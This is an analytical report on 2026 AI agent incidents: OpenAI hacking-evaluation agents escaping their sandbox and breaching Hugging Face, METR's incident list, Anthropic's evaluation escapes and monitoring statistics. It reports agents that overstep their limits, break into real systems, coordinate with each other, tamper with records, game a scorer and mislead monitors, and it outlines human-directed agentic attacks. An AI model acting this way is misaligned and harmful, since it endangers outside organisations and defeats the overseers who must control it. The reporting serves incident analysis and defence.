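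On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and made it their base outside OpenAI's network. Modal says its own platform and isolation held. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Some agents first requested access to private datasets through the normal process, and a few of the requests succeeded.

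Early on 11 July an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to return confidential data, including credentials for its internal systems. At 16:07 UTC agents ran their first command on a worker, one of the machines that process datasets. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. OpenAI calculates that they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together, in under 13 hours.

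The agents moved faster in Hugging Face's own timeline. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of that document by the IT company noze, reports that the agents obtained a credential with administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43, less than seven hours after the first command. The credential carried those rights only because someone had misconfigured the account.

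The timeline also counts the actions that Hugging Face recovered for each day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base outside |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between its systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and reaching source code |
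| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping a foothold and cleaning up |

These add up to 17,613 actions, 44% of them on a single day. That day averaged one action every 11 seconds, which a few people typing commands could match for a while. But Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on the agents' outside base, so the count leaves out anything they did from elsewhere. The table also covers all five days of the campaign, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than two and a half of them.

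Luck probably contributed to the drop on 12 July. At about 01:30 that morning, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The researchers suspect that a process outside the agents' control ended these runs, but they could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

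By Hugging Face's account, the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym. They took more from the company itself. OpenAI lists four private code repositories and credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to source code, while OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository on 13 July and proposed a change that nobody merged. The agents' working copy no longer existed by then, which may explain the difference. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that data may have left even if the logs investigators reviewed show no bulk copying.

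### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that had carried out many thousands of actions. The company said it did not know which model powered the system, but considered it could be a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

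On Sunday 19 July, an alert pointed OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems, where agents had moved on to attacking OpenAI itself. The agents gained administrator access to one of its clusters that day. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its responsibility on 21 July.

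### How much persistence explains

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The two models are about the same size. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. It had trained the model to be persistent, and the training also promoted cooperation between agents.

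That split looks like strong evidence that the training mattered, but its strength depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI had launched, and neither report gives those numbers. Sol agents also took part in the intrusion, and one of them ran code on a Hugging Face worker by reproducing another agent's method. So an agent could take part without the main model's special training, at least after other agents had worked out how.

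Nearly all the exercises the agents discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent that would not give up on an impossible task could only look for a solution outside the task.

Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy, and OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. They may simply have had more time to find it. If an agent has a small chance of coming across the board in each hour of work, agents that work longer will find it more often, even if they are no more determined than the rest.

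Most agents never found the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents launched used it. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Persistence may explain how agents came to the board, but the example of other agents seems to have mattered more once they were there. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

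The board also allowed the work to continue after any single agent stopped. The agent that had first asked for help passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent became one of the board's main organisers. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator rights there. A limit on each run would have ended that run without undoing its progress. This is the case in the earlier arithmetic where an attacker keeps each partial success.

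The agents gained nothing from this effort. Each exercise required a flag, a piece of hidden text that proves the agent has broken in. Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. They did not submit them because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags on 9 July and passed.

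### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agent wanted to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The datasets that the agents opened are consistent with this conclusion. OpenAI (2026) took the same view in its first statement on 21 July, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

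Wijk and colleagues disagree about the emphasis, and think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could make a dishonest solution pass. They had a model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new recruits, on the morning of 11 July. It found that 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It classified the primary motive as the scorer for about 60% of the agents and as solutions or records for about 30%.

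Most agents expressed both interests, so the first pair of figures hardly helps distinguish the two readings. The second pair does, but it relies on a model's classification of which interest came first, which the researchers had no time to check closely. They also found the two motives hard to tell apart, because an agent might read another agent's solution to find out what the scorer accepts.

Their reading still has the advantage of explaining why agents that already had the flags kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI partly agrees with it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the outside report. OpenAI writes that most agents had the correct flag and that, in many cases, they continued because of their beliefs about the scorer. But it still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

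The disagreement over what the agents were looking for affects what might have prevented the attack. Agents that wanted only the solutions would have had a reason to leave after finding them, and removing the solutions from Hugging Face would have removed the temptation. Agents looking for clues about the scorer had no such stopping point. Of the 100 agents, 66 also showed a general interest in credentials or shared systems, and 44 were exploring to see what turned up. Telling the agents how OpenAI really scored the exercises might have prevented the whole attack, but only because they could then have cheated inside the sandbox.

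### What the investigators could and could not see

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the extent of the damage, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how the company handled the incident. Their report, the only outside one on OpenAI's side of the case, therefore can't settle why the alerts failed, and readers depend on OpenAI for that explanation.

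OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also write that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced their drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings.

The researchers received the records of about 1,300 agents, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. The researchers could not rule out that some of them had lied. Some attacking agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions,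 apparently in small tests. However, the researchers traced a random sample of messages back to their authors, and the results suggested that the records covered well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motive.

While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs from the agents' outside base and compared them with its own. It had no access to the agents' reasoning, so it inferred their motive from their actions. Its summary mostly refers to a single agent, whereas Wijk and colleagues count about 700. From the victim's side, hundreds of agents working through one base looked much like one intruder. Most companies that suffer a similar attack will have only the victim's evidence.

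OpenAI had the most complete records and the strongest interest in how the incident was reported. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Where the accounts overlap, they agree on the order of events, so the remaining doubts are mostly about what caused them.

### What resembled a human team

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents behaved much like a human intrusion team. They collected credentials on each machine and used them to reach the next, moving from the workers to the clusters, then to the internal network and the source code. They got in through previously unknown flaws, but noze argues that ordinary mistakes with accounts and keys turned a limited breach into a serious one. Human intruders have relied on such mistakes for decades.

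The agents also divided the work. Some looked for flaws, others looked for credentials, and a few mainly handed out assignments. The most active organiser on the board sent about 10% of all assignments while it was running. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. Agents claimed shared equipment, asked one another to wait, and announced risky steps beforehand so that others could object. These arrangements often failed. One agent went ahead after giving others only about 40 seconds to object, and another complained that another agent had ignored its requests to pause.

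On 11 July, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack within hours, with no pay and little idea of how it would help them. Few human teams could have grown this way. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing their tests, because the results might help the rest. The agents also showed little interest in data unconnected with their tests, whereas human criminals would have seen value in Hugging Face's customers too. The organiser that had hoped to find the exercises' target machines there seems to have lost interest when it found no sign of them.

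The agents' restraint was just as uneven. One proposed on the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, the practice of manipulating people to get into a system, although agents on the board were already using a hijacked application and exposed credentials. According to OpenAI, some agents declined to join after recognising the attack as unethical. Others raised objections and then dropped them. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline.

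No agent warned a person, though Wijk and colleagues searched all their records and found between three and six agents that had considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another saw no user to tell. The agents often tried to get past automated checks, but the researchers found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people.

Schneier compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a student released in 1988 and that disabled much of the early internet, because both were experiments that escaped. The comparison fits the damage better than the mechanism, since the worm repeated what its author had written, while the agents found new routes as old ones closed. Schneier also asks why the United States is not prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law.

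### Why the alerts did not lead to a stop

People at OpenAI had seen much of the problem before the intrusion began, but nobody who could connect their observations knew of all of them. The team that noticed the board in late May and the responders who found it on 27 June both knew that agents were communicating outside the permitted channels. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later were not aware of the board or its significance. They treated the outage as the compromise of one server and closed the routes they had found.

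OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the run continue on 27 June. The test itself probably made the decision harder, because an agent told to hack something will set off security alarms even when it stays within bounds. The staff had to recognise that this activity had gone beyond the exercise, and OpenAI had no clear rules about which behaviour required a stop or who could order one. It has since begun to write them. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, when agents keep working but most of the people who might understand an alert are at home. OpenAI does not cite this as a cause.

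OpenAI had better monitoring that it did not apply to these evaluations. It already used models to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many models in training, looking for signs of misconduct. It says that its present system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the claim benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had used this incident to improve its monitors. An earlier warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

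In the earlier formula for an agent's chance of succeeding before its owner catches it, the agent is caught only when the owner removes it, so the alert on 27 June did not count as catching the agents. The response on 5 July interrupted them for about two days. OpenAI did not begin to shut down the ExploitGym runs permanently until 19 July, twelve days after restarting them.

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools also produced signals during the attack, but the company's systems did not rate them as serious enough and nobody put them together in time. The agents did most of their work at Hugging Face over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

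The intrusion finally came to light through a system that uses a language model to sort security signals and look for links between them. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days. By then it had already cut off the agents' access, about 46 hours after they first ran a command on one of its workers.

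## Records from deployed agents and other incidents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had orders to hack something. Most agents do routine work, such as fixing bugs and booking appointments, and most of their sessions do no harm. AI companies have begun to search the records of such work for agents that overstepped, but they publish few figures on how many they find.

### A million coding tasks

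Shah and Flynn (2026) report in *Securing the future of AI agents* that Google DeepMind has analysed a million coding-agent tasks. A prototype monitor reads the step-by-step record of each task and passes suspicious cases to people for review. DeepMind classifies each flagged event using a list of threats that builds on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques used by real attackers.

Shah and Flynn write that the flagged events often came from agents that had misinterpreted something or were overeager to achieve the user's goal. Most did not come from adversarial intent. So a monitor built to find attackers can also flag agents that mean no harm.

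Shah and Flynn do not give the number of flagged events, so their finding describes the mix of events but not how often they happen. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the remainder matters a good deal to anyone worried about hostile agents. If DeepMind published the counts, a sample of this size could show a lot about how common each kind of event is. By the earlier rule of thumb for a run of failures, a kind of event that never appeared in a million tasks would probably happen fewer than three times per million tasks, provided the monitor could recognise it.

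In DeepMind's *Gram* (2026), Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. Overeagerness explained many of those cases too. As with Siren, the researchers had created the temptation, so the percentage can't be applied to everyday coding.

OpenAI's figures come closer to a rate of misbehaviour in real work. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most about one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories. The rate for unprovoked behaviour must be lower, because many of the alerts came from staff who were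 trying to make the agents misbehave.

OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others they had not reported. This is a useful check, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a session that goes wrong without obvious signs. The figures exclude the hacking evaluations in which the July intrusion began, because OpenAI had not applied this monitoring there.

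Many everyday agent failures do not involve crossing a containment boundary. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents in production, looks for patterns such as switching back and forth between tools or stopping before the work is finished. A sandbox would not prevent these failures, which waste time and money.

### METR's collection of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that clearly went against its user's intention. The list excludes evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR began it for its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

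| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 incidents from public documents happened in real use. An AI agent searched those documents, and METR kept every incident that had enough detail. For the 18 incidents from its own tests, METR quickly reviewed more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating and picked the most interesting ones.

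Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public incidents, probably more because of how much it publishes than because of how badly its models behave. A company that published nothing would not appear in the public part of the list.

METR graded each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the cases include sandbox escapes, fabricated results and attempts by agents to give themselves more access rights.

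Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That conclusion partly reflects how METR gathered the cases, because it would have been unlikely to include an incident in which the agent had erased its record. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not notice or report.

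The most severe incidents came close to what an agent would need to do to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents at the time could not have kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down, but expected this to become more plausible within months. By July, OpenAI's agents had worked from a hijacked application for days before anyone at the company knew.

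METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived or overreached to finish, or to look as if they had. That is a stronger claim about how often agents overstep than METR's list alone could support. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Both statements fit DeepMind's finding that most of the trouble seems to come from agents trying too hard to complete the job they were given.

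### Barriers that were missing

An agent can get into outside systems when a barrier its operators assume is in place is missing. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

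In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of live data. In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems ran it in about an hour. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic could at first contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

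A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it could not abort its task.

Anthropic first described the July cases as closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was simulated. But when Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with changes that made it clearer that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said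 it believed.

The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model continued its attack in most of the runs when Anthropic repeated that session.

The open connection explains how Claude reached those organisations, but not why it attacked them. Anthropic points out that closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, whatever Claude believed. Anthropic later changed its mind, and some events that DeepMind's reviewers attributed to a misunderstanding may also look different on closer study if the reviewers judged intent partly from the agents' written reasoning.

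Missing barriers contributed to several other incidents that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to a test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes a much smaller case. An Australian man, called Andrew in the article, asked a personal assistant running on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to book his morning workouts. The agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. When he asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer from the queue and told him it had "tested" this on the person in first place.

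The agent circumvented the gym's barrier against early booking. But the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's place on the waiting list, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), so any customer who discovered this could have done the same. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, adds that the user had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the agent could not undo it.

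A sandbox on Andrew's computer would not have helped, because the agent needed the booking site to do what he had asked. It had permission to use the site, and the site's poor design gave it control over a stranger's place in the queue. Only the people who ran the booking system could have built the missing barrier, and they may not have known an agent was using it.

### Barriers that gave way, and one that never applied

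OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got out of its sandbox to submit an entry to a public contest. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI was testing it on the contest's task of training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model looked for a weakness, found one after an hour and submitted its entry.

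Earlier models had met the same restriction and given up on that part of the task. This agent broke it because two sets of instructions conflicted, which a person might have cleared up with one question. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, then restored limited access once it had built a monitor that follows whole sessions and can halt them.

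Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that in September OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach a remote chatbot. The agent had apparently found a path that the sandbox left open. The alert of 27 June had not led to such a pause.

The September pause was separate from one that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold.

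The simplest kind of error doesn't require an agent to get past a barrier. After adding its new monitoring, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. In one, several searches had frozen and every shell command hung. The model then issued a command to kill every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so nothing was lost, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity.

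Only luck prevented the damage. The agent was allowed to end those processes, so no barrier was meant to stop it. Ending a stuck process is sensible, but the agent mistakenly included all the others. DeepMind has met errors of this kind too, since Shah and Flynn list unintentional data deletion among the errors their live monitor for the Gemini Spark agent is meant to catch.

A sandbox is not meant to prevent every harm an agent can cause. Anthropic (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that submitted code to a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into accepting it. An agent allowed to post on the web needs no further access to do this.

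### What the counts leave out

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of sessions in which an incident could have happened. METR's list doesn't include that number. Anthropic's searches provide two, which give very different rates. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents as severe. Counting the one from January, the total is seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

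The second calculation used a larger pool of runs, but Claude's behaviour was the same. The share of runs that went wrong among those with both an open connection and an obstacle in the way would be more useful to an owner, but neither pool isolates those runs. When Anthropic recreated such a situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

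These results fit the earlier formula r = q × m. The incidents were rare among all runs mainly because the situation was rare (a small q), while the model's tendency to misuse the opening (m) was high. The 80% comes from a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far such results apply to real systems. But if a configuration error created the same situation in every session, incidents could be far more common than the "one in 69 million" an owner had relied on.

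Disclosure depends on the companies. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so the public might otherwise never have heard of those cases. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, and it has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate these four.

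Searches also miss things. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access, including the run from January. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew by then what it was looking for, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

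Quiet misconduct is even harder to count. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. METR does not think current models could easily do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model has to do much of its planning in writing that a monitor can read.

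A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested newer monitors on the records of its three July incidents. One that reviews sessions afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also raises the concern that a monitoring model might protect another model by declining to report it.

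Companies can measure some of this error. *Wink* calibrated its classifiers against samples that people had labelled, and DeepMind tracks recall, the share of misaligned behaviour that its monitors catch. But a company can calculate recall only from cases it knows about, including ones it stages itself.

### One session in 100,000

At the earlier rate of one bad session in 100,000, a company that runs a million sessions a month should expect ten cases a month, or 120 a year. If the cases are independent, the chance of a month with none is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. A developer who runs 5,000 sessions a year with the same agent should expect one case every 20 years.

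The company then has to find the ten cases. If its monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, it will raise nine genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones each month. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours, roughly a full-time job. After dismissing a hundred false alarms in a row, a reviewer may well dismiss a genuine one.

Cutting false alarms tenfold would make about one alarm in 12 genuine, but a stricter monitor would probably miss more real cases. A second check can help. In its wide search, Anthropic used a first scan to narrow 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, about 2%, and then had Claude review those. However, a second check can't catch cases that the first scan missed.

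Most of the company's 120 cases a year might be trivial, such as an agent reading a folder it had no need to open. But if one in a hundred did lasting damage, the company would have about a 70% chance of at least one damaging case in a year. Finding that case the next morning would be too late to prevent the damage. DeepMind's plan therefore reserves delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and calls for monitors that can block the most dangerous actions before they run.

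## Case reports: people who use agents to break in

Unlike the agents in those records, some agents are ordered to attack real organisations, and investigators have published several accounts of these attacks. Here the agent is the remote intruder, working for a person who wants it to succeed.

### A state-linked campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

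The operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They also decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests, but doesn't say how it counted a unit of work. It also gives two examples of how long the operators and Claude each spent.

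| Stage | Agent's work | Person's review |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a system | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the short times go together and the long times go together, the person was busy for 3–5% of the total time. At that ratio, one person could keep about 20 to 30 agents working.

That figure leaves out the time lost to Claude's mistakes. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking was also the one part of the campaign that the group could not speed up by adding agents, so false claims used up the operators' time, its scarcest resource.

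At its peak the campaign made several requests a second, and this sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It could do this because the agents ran on its service. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own machines, only the victims could have noticed.

### How the method spread

Anthropic described the campaign as the first documented case of its kind. By September 2026, every class of attacker the company had investigated was working in much the same way, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

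One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. The month-long campaign used stolen keys to AI services, so other customers paid for it. The hacktivist had a higher success rate than a state-linked group that broke into a handful of its 30 targets, but a think tank is probably an easier target than a government agency or a large technology company.

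Anthropic also investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one intrusion they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work.

The clearest example of persistence comes from a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose members included two undergraduates. The group's agents kept looking for flaws in security products while the members were away, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

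*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a lone attacker who needed 72 hours for an attack that would normally take weeks, according to the security company Sygnia. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) covers an extortion attack that an agent planned and carried out entirely without human direction, according to the security company Sysdig.

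In the cases Anthropic investigated, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Autonomy made operations faster, larger and cheaper, but the damage depended on many other things, such as what the victim had to lose.

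Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases can't show what share of attacks involve agents. They may also understate what agents can now do, because Anthropic found no hacking of this kind on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

### An intrusion seen from the victim's side

Sysdig recorded an intrusion on 10 May 2026 in which the attacker entered through a known flaw in an internet-facing program, found credentials and copied an entire internal database. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) attributes the work after entry to an agent. Sysdig saw only the commands that arrived, whereas Anthropic could read what the attackers in its case asked Claude to do.

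Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, but the timestamps in the same account span about 69 minutes. The timeline lists no activity for 48 of those minutes. Clark suggests that the attacker was then moving stolen credentials from one set of tools to another. The rest of the attack took about six minutes, and its last stage, copying the database, took 113 seconds. If a person was moving the credentials by hand, that step took far longer than everything the agent did afterwards.

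Sysdig never saw a model, so Clark inferred that one was involved. Among the commands was a remark in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", that read like a note to self. The attacker also formatted output as if a program would read it, and used details from one result in the next command. Clark accepts that a careful human programmer might produce any one of the formatting signs, but bases the inference on all of them appearing together in under two minutes.

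One of the arguments is weaker than Clark suggests. The attacker asked for parts of the database whose names, Clark says, it had no evidence for, but it had requested a list of those names eight seconds earlier and may have read it. That would be consistent with an agent, but also with a well-written script. Clark names neither the victim nor the model, so outsiders can't settle the question. Sysdig also sells tools for detecting such attacks.

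Clark says the change is in cost, not capability. An attacker who uses scripts has to pay someone to write and adapt them for each kind of target. An agent works out its commands as it goes, so the attacker pays for tokens instead. An agent can also continue after an unexpected result, such as a failed login, that would stop many scripts.

### Old weaknesses, found sooner

Single cases can't show whether such attacks are becoming common. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Martin gives no counts, and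 some of the increase may come from organisations getting better at recognising agents.

The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses designed for security staff who test their own organisation's defences. They ran these on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC as saying that some services went down and some attackers gained footholds that agents or people could use later.

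The NCSC found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without such tools. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools could do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the US agency CISA also concluded, on 30 November, that the frameworks changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques or the vulnerabilities.

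Attacks that use only known techniques can do more damage if they search more thoroughly. Suppose a company has 2,000 machines, accounts and keys that an outsider could test, and has secured all but two. An intruder with time to test a random tenth of them has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. An agent that tests all 2,000 will find both, provided it recognises them. Good practice would prevent this attack, but only if the company applied it without exception. The NCSC makes a similar point that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

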